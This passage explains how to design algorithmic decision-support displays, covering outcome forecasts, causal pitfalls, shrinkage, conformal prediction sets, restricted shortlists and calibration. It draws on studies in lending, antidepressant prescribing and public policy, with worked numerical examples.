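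Experience might reduce the problem. Undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 among those who had. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice could explain part of the gap between working alone and working with a silent AI. The comparison between shown and hidden predictions doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to those groups.

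When people know that a system withholds some information, the designer should therefore judge the value of showing it by comparing the errors people make when they see it with the errors they make when they see a notice that it was withheld. Both measurements should come from people using the selective system. The designer should also weight each kind of error by the harm it does. If only undertreatment counted, hiding the AI's mistakes would have had no benefit for these clinicians.

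## Showing the expected outcome of each option

A recommendation alone doesn't show what would happen if the decision maker did something else. The designer can add a forecast for each available action, such as the profit from lending and from refusing, or the chance of recovery on each drug. These forecasts show how much is at stake, how close the options are, and which goal the algorithm is maximising.

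### Close cases and lopsided ones

In each of the four applications below, the bank again stands to gain 1,000 dollars or lose 4,000, and the loan officer has private evidence against the recommendation. That evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3 where the algorithm recommends refusal and 1/3 where it recommends lending.

| Algorithm's chance of repayment | Recommendation | Expected profit from lending | Profit after the officer's evidence | Best decision |
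|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | Refuse | −$100 | +$570 | Override |
| 40% | Refuse | −$2,000 | −$667 | Follow |
| 82% | Lend | +$100 | −$985 | Override |
| 98% | Lend | +$900 | +$712 | Follow |

An officer who sees only "refuse" cannot tell the two applications apart. Yet if the officer's evidence is worthless, overriding the recommendation costs 100 dollars on average for the first application and 2,000 for the second. Evidence with a ratio of just over 1.1 justifies lending to the first applicant, but lending to the second requires a ratio above 6.

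When all loans are the same size, an officer who can do the arithmetic can work out the expected outcome from the percentage alone. A forecast in dollars adds more when the amounts at stake vary. On a loan ten times as large, a 78% chance of repayment means an expected loss of 1,000 dollars, so that application deserves a longer review than a small one with the same score.

The officer can also see from a label such as "expected profit on this loan" what the algorithm has left out. If refusing would drive away a customer whose other business is worth 300 dollars, the officer can include that loss when comparing the options.

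Kidney transplants show how much the goal can matter. *Predicting graft and patient outcomes following kidney transplantation* notes that clinicians have no reliable tools for predicting what will happen if they accept an organ or decline it and wait. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes a survey in which Mehrotra and others showed 605 patients hypothetical offers with forecasts for both options. The average patient would take a kidney expected to last 6.5 years to avoid waiting two more years for one expected to last 11. An algorithm that maximised the life of the transplant would advise that patient to wait. Younger patients and those not yet on dialysis were more willing to wait.

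People don't necessarily use forecasts as the table suggests. In the 2022 pilot study of predicted outcomes as explanations, showing lay participants the expected result of each choice about peer-to-peer loans made them rely on the recommendations more, especially the wrong ones. A dollar figure may look like a stronger reason to follow a recommendation.

### Officials who undervalue impact

People can also have a forecast and not know how to use it. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, studied 191 employees from 22 US federal agencies, all of whom work with evidence about public programs. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programs and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding, with options from under $1,000 to $1 billion.

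Toma and Bell randomly varied three features of the program descriptions: how many people the program reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it changed an outcome that matters in itself, such as enrolment in a health group, or only a step towards it, such as clicks on an advertisement. They combined these features into a single measure, person-years of impact.

Elasticity is the percentage by which a valuation rises when impact rises by 1%. It would be 1 if officials valued programs in proportion to their impact, but it was only 0.33. At that rate, a program with 1,000 times the impact gets about 10 times the valuation. Officials responded more to how long the effects lasted (0.58) than to the number of people reached (0.24) or the type of outcome (0.23).

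Toma and Bell then tested two aids. The first showed the highest-impact version of a program beside a version that was worse on one feature. The second, an impact calculator, converted each price on the list into an annual cost per person helped, which officials could have worked out themselves. The researchers repeated the experiment with 500 members of the US public, who made some of their decisions with both aids.

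| Elasticity | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Gain from side-by-side display | +0.26 | +0.25 |
| Gain from impact calculator | +0.20 | +0.17 |
| Gain from either aid, pooled | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Gain from both aids together | Not tested | +0.39 |

The difference between the two aids among officials could easily be due to chance. Both aids worked mainly by lowering the valuations of low-impact programs. Officials who had used an aid were no more sensitive to impact when they later decided without one, so they learned nothing lasting from either.

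The calculator changed valuations without adding any information, so the unaided answers can't have been settled preferences. In another sign of this, the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that when Toma and Bell asked the public how much people's valuations change if impact grows tenfold, the most common answer was tenfold. An elasticity below 1 still isn't necessarily a mistake, since an official may gain something from launching any program, however small.

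The choices were hypothetical and had no right answers, so the experiment shows that the aids made people more sensitive to impact, not that they led to better spending. The side-by-side display was also tested on an easy case, because showing two versions of a program that differ in one feature draws attention to that feature, whereas real proposals differ in many ways at once. Toma and Bell (2024) published the study in the *Journal of Public Economics* and again concluded that the aids make valuations more responsive.

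### Large effects crowd out doubts about the evidence

Officials can also trust a forecast too much. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), a study from Harvard's People Lab, surveyed 1,713 employees and elected officials of US cities and counties in November 2025. Each respondent compared four pairs of hypothetical program evaluations and chose which program, if any, to recommend. Tables describing the evaluations listed 15 kinds of evidence, which the researchers varied at random.

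| Change in the evidence | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | +8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of not | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | +2.2 (not significant) |

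A large effect raised recommendations about as much when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomised experiment. It also made the evaluation seem more credible, although nothing else about the evaluation had changed.

Across the scenarios, officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a program with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change than when they saw it in percentage points or standard deviations. In the housing scenario, for example, 6% of renters faced eviction and the standard deviation across cities was 3 percentage points, so a fall of half a standard deviation was the same as a fall of 1.5 points, or 25%.

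These officials seem far more sensitive to impact than those Toma and Bell studied, but their task was easier because they compared two programs on one screen and never had to put a price on either. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, so the exact figures may not hold for local government as a whole. Still, designers can expect a large predicted benefit to be persuasive even when the evidence behind it is poor.

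### Doctors who see a forecast for each drug

Much of the recent evidence from professionals concerns antidepressants, where doctors have many options and few ways to tell which will suit a patient. Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomly assigned 47 clinicians to work with or without a decision-support system. The system ranked eight drugs and two combinations by the patient's predicted chance of remission (having few remaining symptoms). Clinicians could prescribe whatever they liked.

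Twelve of the 42 patients whose clinicians had the system went into remission (28.6%), compared with none of the 19 others. That difference is statistically significant, but the same test would not have given a significant result if two patients in the smaller group had gone into remission, which is about the number Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected. The trial ended early for lack of money, and clinicians with the system recruited far more patients, which may mean that they were more motivated.

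It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed. The system included treatment guidelines that adapted to the patient's progress, and clinicians used these throughout. About two-thirds of the clinicians opened the forecasts at the first visit, and hardly any did later, as the designers intended. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked for the company behind the system or held shares in it.

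A larger trial tested PETRUSHKA, a tool that Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025) describe in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*. The patient first says which side effects they most want to avoid. Doctor and patient then see three drugs, each with the predicted chances of those side effects and up to five dots showing how strongly the tool recommends it. The drug's name appears only after they choose.

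*Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2026) describes a study of 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK. After eight weeks, 17% of patients whose antidepressant was chosen with the PETRUSHKA tool had stopped taking it, compared with 27% under usual care. At 24 weeks, the PETRUSHKA group also reported fewer symptoms, but these patients knew that the tool had helped to choose their drug, and many results were missing. Assessors who didn't know which patients had used the tool found no significant difference in symptoms.

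The tool helped patients less in Canada, where psychiatrists used it, than in Brazil and the UK, where it was tested in primary care. The researchers suggest that psychiatrists already tailor treatment well. The trial cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of asking patients what they care about. Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, told ConsultantLive in *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation* that separating the two effects would take a different design and a much larger sample.

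### A forecast is not the effect of acting

Readers use all these displays to compare options, and the comparison is valid only if the forecasts describe what each action would cause. An algorithm trained on past cases learns what happened under past practice. Suppose some borrowers rarely defaulted because officers always phoned them after a missed payment. The algorithm will rate similar borrowers as low risk, but if an officer decides not to phone them because of that rating, the forecast will no longer hold.

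Forecasts for several actions can mislead even more. In this invented example, a bank has sometimes given struggling borrowers a payment holiday, mostly those in the worst trouble:

| Borrowers | With a holiday | Defaults | Without one | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild trouble | 100 | 10% | 800 | 15% |
| Severe trouble | 400 | 40% | 100 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 34% | 900 | 20% |

Borrowers given a holiday defaulted less often in both groups. But if the bank's files don't record how much trouble a borrower was in, the algorithm can learn only the combined rates in the bottom row, and the screen will show a 34% risk of default with a holiday and 20% without. If the rates within each group reflect the holiday's real effect, about 21% of borrowers would default if everybody got a holiday, and about 31% if nobody did. The display would therefore wrongly favor refusing the holiday, even though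 both its figures match the records.

*Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) states the general rule that past links between actions and outcomes can support a forecast, but a claim about what would happen if the action changed needs causal assumptions and evidence for them. One reason is that people may have chosen past actions in response to something nobody recorded.

Randomised trials avoid this problem, because chance decides who gets which treatment, but their participants may differ from ordinary patients. PETRUSHKA's designers combined the two kinds of data. They used the health records of 187,757 English patients on one drug, fluoxetine, to predict how a given patient would do on it. They then added the difference between fluoxetine and each other drug, estimated from 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants:

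$$\text{outcome on drug X}=\text{predicted outcome on fluoxetine}+\text{effect of X relative to fluoxetine}$$

Only the second term has to be causal to rank drugs correctly by their effect on symptoms. The method still assumes that differences found in trials hold for patients in ordinary care. A bank could do something similar by randomly offering payment holidays to some borrowers for whom officers see no clear reason to offer or refuse one.

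### Value judgements inside a single figure

When each option has several outcomes, designers often combine them into one score, as in PETRUSHKA's dots, and someone has to decide how much each outcome counts. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic but simulated forecasts for a patient with moderate depression. The last two columns below add a simple score, the chance of remission minus a penalty for each percentage point of side-effect risk.

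| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction | Fatigue | Score, penalty 0.2 | Score, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% | 11% | 37.8 | 25.5 |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% | 8% | 39.1 | 31.8 |
| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 36.8 | 29.0 |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% | 35% | 23.4 | −3.0 |
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% | 3% | 37.2 | 34.4 |

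Given the same forecasts, sertraline ranks first if only remission counts, venlafaxine if side effects count a little, and bupropion if they count more. A doctor who sees only the ranking cannot tell whether it reflects the evidence or somebody's view of how bad weight gain is.

PETRUSHKA gives equal weight to relief of symptoms, the chance that the patient will keep taking the drug, and side effects. Patients can change how much each side effect counts relative to the others, but not how much side effects count overall. Side effects may be counted twice, because they also lead people to stop taking drugs. Toma and Bell's calculator contains a similar judgement, because it treats helping 1,000 people for one year as equal to helping 100 people for ten years.

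Kleinerman and colleagues tested three ways of handling the weights with 22 physicians. One version of the display showed only the separate forecasts, another ranked the drugs using weights fixed by three senior psychiatrists, and the third let physicians set the weights with sliders. Each physician chose a drug for a fictional patient, used one version, and chose again, then repeated this with the other versions and other patients.

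Physicians rated the sliders most useful, at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the fixed weights and 3.3 for the separate forecasts. They changed their first choice in 33.3% of cases with the sliders, 15.8% with the fixed weights and 26.3% with the separate forecasts. These were about six, three and five changes, too few to rank the displays. The cases also had no right or wrong choice, so the changes don't show that any display improved decisions.

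Even a forecast of a single outcome involves a judgement if it is an average. Suppose a new repayment plan recovers 100 dollars more than the old one from nine borrowers in ten, but 2,000 less from the tenth. The new plan does better with most borrowers but recovers 110 dollars less per borrower on average. *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) develops methods for identifying which action is most likely to be best for an individual, instead of which has the best average. A bank with thousands of loans should care about the average, but a patient who will take one drug may want to know which is most likely to be best for them. That is harder to estimate because nobody observes the same person under both treatments.

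### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Forecasts can be correct on average for every option and still be too high for the option that people choose. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens because every estimate contains some error, and the top-ranked option is more likely than the others to have been overestimated.

In Smith and Winkler's illustration, three options all have a true value of zero. Their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Whoever picks the highest estimate is picking the largest of three errors, whose average is

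$$E[\max(e_1,e_2,e_3)]=\frac{3}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 0.85$$

The chosen option will therefore fall short of its forecast by 0.85 on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. With ten equally good options, the number AID-ME ranked, the average shortfall would be about 1.54. The shortfall is smaller if the errors tend to go in the same direction, since a shared error shifts every estimate equally. It is also smaller when the true values are further apart, because chance then has less effect on which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a *Correction* to their simulated figures for such cases, but this pattern remained.

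*Effectiveness of common antidepressants* shows how large the problem could become. It divides patients into 16,770 subgroups by medical history and finds the drug with the best results in each. About 33% of the 9.2 million recorded episodes of depression ended in remission. The researchers project that about 51% would have if every patient had received the best drug for their subgroup and it had worked as well as the records suggest. Unless the researchers corrected for chance, some of these drugs probably ranked first only by chance in a small subgroup. The results may also reflect which patients doctors chose to give each drug to.

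Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which statisticians call shrinkage. It moves each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and moves it further when the estimate is less reliable. If true values have mean m and variance τ², and an estimate has error variance σ², then

$$\text{adjusted estimate}=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{estimate}-m)$$

Suppose repayment plans recover 9,000 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000 between plans. The bank estimates that plan A will recover 12,000, with a standard error of 3,000 because few borrowers have tried it. It estimates 11,000 for plan B, with a standard error of 1,000. Shrinking each estimate toward the average according to its reliability leaves plan A with 4/13 of its lead over the average, or about 9,900 in total. Plan B keeps 4/5 of its lead and comes to 10,600, so the bank should choose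 B. If both estimates were equally reliable, shrinkage would lower the expected gain without changing the order.

If the assumptions are right, each adjusted figure is the option's expected value given all the bank's estimates, so choosing the highest no longer leads to disappointment on average. But the designer has to know the mean and the spread. If the bank judges the spread from three or four plans, it may shrink the estimates far too much or too little, and an exceptional plan will look ordinary until more data arrive. Using the wrong reference group also distorts the figures, for example if the bank shrinks the estimate for a small-business plan towards the average for household plans.

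Shrinkage also corrects only for random error. In the payment-holiday example, more data would make the misleading 34% and 20% more precise, so the formula would barely change them. Before shrinking the forecasts, the designer therefore has to make sure that they describe the effects of acting. The designer should also show how uncertain the adjusted figures are.

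## Showing alternatives and shortlists

Forecasts can only help people compare the options they think of or see on the screen. Suppose a borrower falls behind and the bank's software recommends a payment holiday. If the loan officer finds the holiday acceptable, she will probably approve it without looking for alternatives. With no recommendation, she would have to come up with options herself, and might consider extending the loan or moving the payment date to just after payday. Accepting the first adequate option saves her effort, as skipping the check did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters, but the bank bears the cost if another option was better.

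A list makes it easier to consider more than one option. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who assesses skin conditions from patients' photographs and has little time for each. Without a list, the conditions that come to mind may depend on which patients the doctor has seen lately. But with a list, the doctor may give less thought to a condition missing from it than they would have with no list. The designer has to decide how many options to show and whether the person may choose anything else.

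### Building a prediction set

A fixed list of the model's three most likely answers is too long in a clear case and may be too short in a difficult one. Conformal prediction varies the length. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), and it works with any existing model. The designer picks an error target, such as 10%, and the method produces lists, which statisticians call prediction sets, that leave out the right answer no more often than that on average.

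With 99 past patients and a 10% error target, the most common version works like this:

1. Take 99 past patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. If the model gave it 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model was far off.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
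4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis, and list all those at or below the cut-off.

In general, with n past cases and an error target of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The screen then lists every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%, as for these invented patients:

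| Patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | Melanoma | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 4% | 2% | 1% | Eczema |
| B | 45% | 30% | 21% | 4% | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |
| C | 55% | 30% | 3% | 12% | Eczema, psoriasis |

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated, though a poor model will produce long lists. The method suits questions with many possible answers. It is less useful for a loan application, where the only answers a list could include are "repay" and "default".

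### What 90% coverage promises

Coverage is the share of cases in which the list contains the right answer. The 90% is an average over all patients and over the samples of 99 past patients that the designer might have drawn. With any one sample of 99, long-run coverage will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With 1,000 past patients, the difference will typically be about 1 point.

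The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so one-item lists might contain the right answer 98% of the time and long lists only 75%. Hullman and colleagues point out that no method can guarantee the rate for every case without further assumptions about the data, although some applied papers describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

The guarantee also does not hold within each group. Suppose 900 patients have common conditions and 100 have rare ones. If the lists include the right diagnosis for 95% of the first group and 45% of the second, coverage is 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the list contains it. That expert's accuracy on each condition equals the list's coverage of it, so here the expert would correctly diagnose only 45% of the patients with rare conditions.

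A designer can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, given enough past cases. With a 10% error target, each group needs at least nine cases; with fewer, the method has to list every option. But equal coverage may not produce equally good decisions. In experiments with people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that sets with equal coverage for every group widened the gaps between groups more than ordinary sets did. A likely reason is that groups that are harder to predict need longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are harder to use. Giving each group lists of similar length led to smaller gaps.

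The cut-off also doesn't depend on how dangerous a condition is. Patient C has a 12% chance of melanoma, which most doctors would want to know about, but the screen leaves it out. A designer could fix this by setting a much lower cut-off for dangerous conditions.

Even a list that contains the right answer doesn't show which item is most likely. Such a list is most useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome. For patient B, a steroid cream would help with eczema but could make ringworm worse, so a cautious doctor would test for ringworm first. A doctor who wants the best result on average also needs the probabilities. The next section covers how to show them.

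### Lists that advise

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran an early randomised test of whether these lists help people. They assigned 450 online participants to one of three tasks and one of three displays: no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a prediction set. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and participants could ignore them.

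| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average length of prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object shown for a fifth of a second | 83.3% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 67.2% | 2.49 |
| Say what kind of thing a name refers to | 91.1% | 1.82 |

Participants were more accurate with prediction sets than with three-item lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists. But on that task and the task with names, they would have done better still by copying the model's top answer. No group saw only the top answer, so the experiment can't establish whether a list is better than a single recommendation. Prediction sets helped most when they contained one item, which is in effect a recommendation.

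Longer lists were less useful. When Cresswell and colleagues gave a new group emotion lists that averaged 2.77 items instead of 2.49, accuracy was 56.9%. Lists didn't consistently save time either, perhaps because people have to read them. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, people with lists tended to do worse than people with no help.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compares prediction sets with single recommendations. Its 600 participants sorted photographs into 1,000 categories with no help, the model's top answer, its top ten, or a prediction set. On easy images, prediction sets were no better than the simpler displays and sometimes worse. They helped somewhat with images the researchers had distorted with effects such as blur or frost. On the hardest of these, the model's top answer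 was almost always wrong and its top ten often missed the right answer, but the prediction sets contained it nine times out of ten. This was because the sets were very long, averaging 30 items for one group of hard images and 91 for another. The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these images, because they differ from the past cases used to set the cut-off.

### Order and decoys

The order of a list also affects what people choose. *In Google We Trust* (2007), an eye-tracking study of search results by Pan and colleagues, found that students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links were less relevant. Listing options in order of the model's confidence is therefore close to recommending the first one. This is useful if the order is informative, but counterproductive if the designer wants people to consider every option. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the model's ranking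 from participants, while the prediction sets in the 1,000-category experiment were sorted by confidence, but comparing the two doesn't show how much order matters.

An option that nobody should choose can also change what people do choose. Suppose the officer is comparing three repayment plans:

| Plan | Amount recovered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 3 years |
| B | $9,000 | 1 year |
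| C | $9,800 | 4 years |

Plan C is worse than A in both respects but recovers more than B. Huber, Payne and Puto showed in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) that adding an option like C, known as a decoy, makes people more likely to choose the option that beats it, here plan A. Software that picks options by their closeness to the best score can easily produce decoys. A shortlist of the two plans that recover the most would show A and C and leave out B, the only real alternative to A. The designer can avoid this by first removing any plan that another plan beats on every outcome.

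### Lists that restrict the choice

Some systems let people choose only from the list. If the right answer is missing, the person is certain to be wrong, so accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often people are right when the list contains the answer. In this invented example, a list of medium length does best:

| Lists | Coverage | Right when the answer is listed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
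| Long | 98% | 84% | 82.3% |
| Medium | 94% | 92% | 86.5% |
| Short | 86% | 99% | 85.1% |

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared people who had to choose from a shortlist with people who could also click "Other" and pick a different category. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 online participants, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Participants restricted to the shortlist were more accurate than those with the "Other" button at every useful cut-off.

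To find the best cut-off with fewer responses, the researchers assumed that anyone who finds the right answer in a list would also find it in a shorter list that still contains it, and that anyone who misses it would also miss it in a longer one. Each response then shows what would have happened at many other cut-offs. Trying the middle one of 120 possible cut-offs settles at least about half of the rest, so about seven responses are enough to get a result for all of them. Nobody can check this assumption for an individual, but on average people were less accurate with longer lists, except on easy images.

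The reason restriction worked is less clear. The "Other" button helps when the list lacks the right answer and does harm when people abandon a list that contains it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with the button found the right answer outside the list much less often than they answered wrongly when the list contained it. But those wrong answers include wrong choices from the list, which restriction would not have prevented. The participants also had only the photograph to go on, whereas a doctor who has just seen a test result may have a good reason to leave the list.

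Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measure this cost of restriction. They count a case as harm if the person would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. Under the same assumption about shorter lists, this happens exactly when the person's own answer is right and the list omits it. A designer can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, by collecting unaided decisions and checking which of the correct ones the list would have ruled out. To keep expected harm below a cap, the designer chooses a cut-off for which

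$$\frac{\text{harmful cases}+1}{n+1}\le\text{cap}$$

With 99 past cases and a 5% cap, that allows at most four harmful cases. A 1% cap allows none.

When Straitouri and colleagues applied this to the photographs, every restriction did some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap. The measure counts all mistakes equally, so a hospital would also need to check which correct diagnoses the list would block.

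### Restricting a series of actions

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, extended restriction to tasks where each action affects the next situation. Their system scores every available action with an AI agent and rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst gets 0. People may take the best action or any other whose score meets the condition

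$$\text{score}+W\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where ε, between 0 and 1, sets how much choice people have, and W is a small random boost. At ε = 1 people can do anything, and at ε = 0 they have almost no choice. If ε is 0.10, an action scored 0.95 is always available. With the amount of randomness used in the experiment, an action scored 0.88 is available only about 5% of the time.

The random boost makes average results change smoothly as ε changes, so testing one value also gives information about nearby values. The tuning algorithm divides the range of ε into intervals and tries the midpoint of each on real people. It drops intervals whose results are far below the best, splits the rest in half, and repeats.

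In the experiment, 1,600 online participants each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step they chose one burning square to put out, and the system greyed out the squares they weren't allowed to pick. At the best setting, players using the system scored 29.65% better than people playing freely and 2.31% better than the AI agent alone. The score depends on how many squares burn. For example, if people playing freely lost 50 squares, the agent would lose about 36 and players using the system about 35.

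Most of the gain therefore came from steering people towards what the agent would have done anyway. The small advantage over the agent is statistically significant, but the researchers measured it on the same games they used to choose the best setting. This tends to exaggerate a gain, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. Even a small advantage is notable, because the people and the agent saw the same map. A loan officer with information the system lacks might add more, but would also lose more when the system blocked the right action.

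### One rule instead of a list

A designer can also improve a series of decisions by teaching people a short rule and leaving every choice open. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, developed an algorithm that finds such a rule, which they call a tip, from records of how people have played. A tip has the form "in situations like this, do that". The algorithm needs a measure Q(s, a) of the best total result still achievable after taking action a in situation s. It then estimates the value of each possible tip from K past games:

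$$\text{gain}\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{\text{games}}\sum_{\text{steps}}\big[Q(s,a_{\text{tip}})-Q(s,a_{\text{person}})\big]$$

The algorithm looks for the mistake that wastes the most time on average across players, which may not be the most common one. If 80% of players make an error that wastes a fifth of a minute, correcting it saves an average of 0.16 minutes per game. Correcting an error that only 30% make but that wastes four minutes saves an average of 1.2 minutes. The formula assumes that people follow the tip and that doing so doesn't much change the situations they meet later.

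In the test, online participants ran a virtual kitchen, assigning a chef, a sous-chef and a server to chop, cook and plate four burgers as fast as possible. In the harder version, with 1,011 participants, the chef left after two rounds. The algorithm's tip for the remaining four rounds was "Server should cook twice". Earlier players had recommended that the server cook once. A simpler algorithm, which imitated the best strategy without accounting for which actions mattered, gave the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice".

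With the first tip, participants finished the last round in 37.1 steps on average, significantly faster than any other group, and 19% of them achieved the best possible time of 34 steps, compared with fewer than 1% in the other groups. The plating tip was part of the best strategy, but it made people slower than no tip did, because plating comes at the end, when there is little time left to save.

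People followed the most useful tip less readily than the tip from earlier players. Having the server cook looked wrong because the server cooks slowly, and some participants said they ignored the advice until their own approach failed. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Participants also picked up other parts of the best strategy that nobody had shown them, which suggests they understood why the tip worked.

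The researchers chose a game whose best strategy they could calculate. A bank can't calculate the best way to manage struggling borrowers, so it would have to learn from the records of its most successful officers, as Bastani and colleagues suggest for similar cases. The algorithm might then recommend habits of those officers that didn't cause their success.

### Evidence for and against each option

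Lists and tips both tell people which options the algorithm favours. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a system that instead shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis the person chooses to consider, without recommending any. Miller argues that people who see a recommendation first tend either to accept it or to dismiss it, and that explaining the recommendation does little to make them think through the alternatives.

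Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built and tested a version in *Towards the New XAI*. It gives each piece of evidence a weight equal to the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. For the hypothesis that an applicant will repay, the job letter has a ratio of 3 and so a weight of +1.1, while a recent missed payment has a ratio of 1/4 and a weight of −1.4. If the two are independent, the officer can add the weights to get −0.3, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.75, so together they count slightly against repayment.

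In one set of experiments, people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions than people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, and relied on the AI less. They also did better than people who saw an explanation without a recommendation. However, they slightly more often failed to use the AI when it was right.

With this display, anyone who knows the base rates and adds up the weights for each hypothesis can still work out which one the algorithm would have recommended. The display also takes more effort to use than a recommendation, and an officer who asks only about a favourite hypothesis may never see the evidence for its rivals. A designer can reduce that risk by showing the evidence for every serious option at once, but the screen then becomes as hard to read as a long list.

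## Showing uncertainty

An officer who sees a recommendation, a forecast or a shortlist has to judge how far to trust it. The designer can show the algorithm's confidence in its prediction for this applicant, such as a 70% chance of repayment, or its overall accuracy, such as 75% of past predictions correct. An algorithm that is right 75% of the time might be right in 99% of one half of its cases and 51% of the other half. The bank can use overall accuracy to decide whether to adopt the algorithm, and the officer can use its confidence in each case to decide when to question it.

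### Why calibrated confidence can mislead

Designers usually aim for calibrated confidence. But calibration is an average over everyone with the same score, and it can fail among the applicants an officer already feels sure about. In this invented example, the officer forms an impression of each of 400 applicants before seeing the score:

| Score | Officer's impression | Applicants | Share who repay | Profit from lending to all of them |
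|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Doubtful | 100 | 50% | −$150,000 |
| 70% | Favourable | 100 | 90% | +$50,000 |
| 85% | Doubtful | 100 | 95% | +$75,000 |
| 85% | Favourable | 100 | 75% | −$25,000 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, since 140 of the 200 applicants with a 70% score repay, as do 170 of the 200 with an 85% score. The officer's impressions are informative too, because 82.5% of the favoured applicants repay, compared with 72.5% of the others. Yet among favoured applicants, those with the higher score repay less often. This could happen if the officer favours some low scorers because of job letters that the algorithm can't see, and some high scorers because of polished paperwork that misleads both the officer and the algorithm.

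The most profitable policy is to lend only to favoured applicants scored 70% and doubtful ones scored 85%, which earns 125,000 dollars. An officer is unlikely to discover it, because anyone who lends to favoured applicants scored 70% will naturally lend to those scored 85% as well. If more confidence, whether the officer's or the algorithm's, can never turn a loan into a refusal, the officer's best policy is to refuse only the doubtful applicants scored 70%, which earns 100,000 dollars.

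Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many decision problems like this one. In each, the algorithm is perfectly calibrated and the person's confidence is informative, but every rule that places more trust in higher confidence does worse than the best policy. This can happen even if the score is the true probability given everything in the file. The proof does not show how common such problems are.

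### Calibrating within levels of the person's confidence

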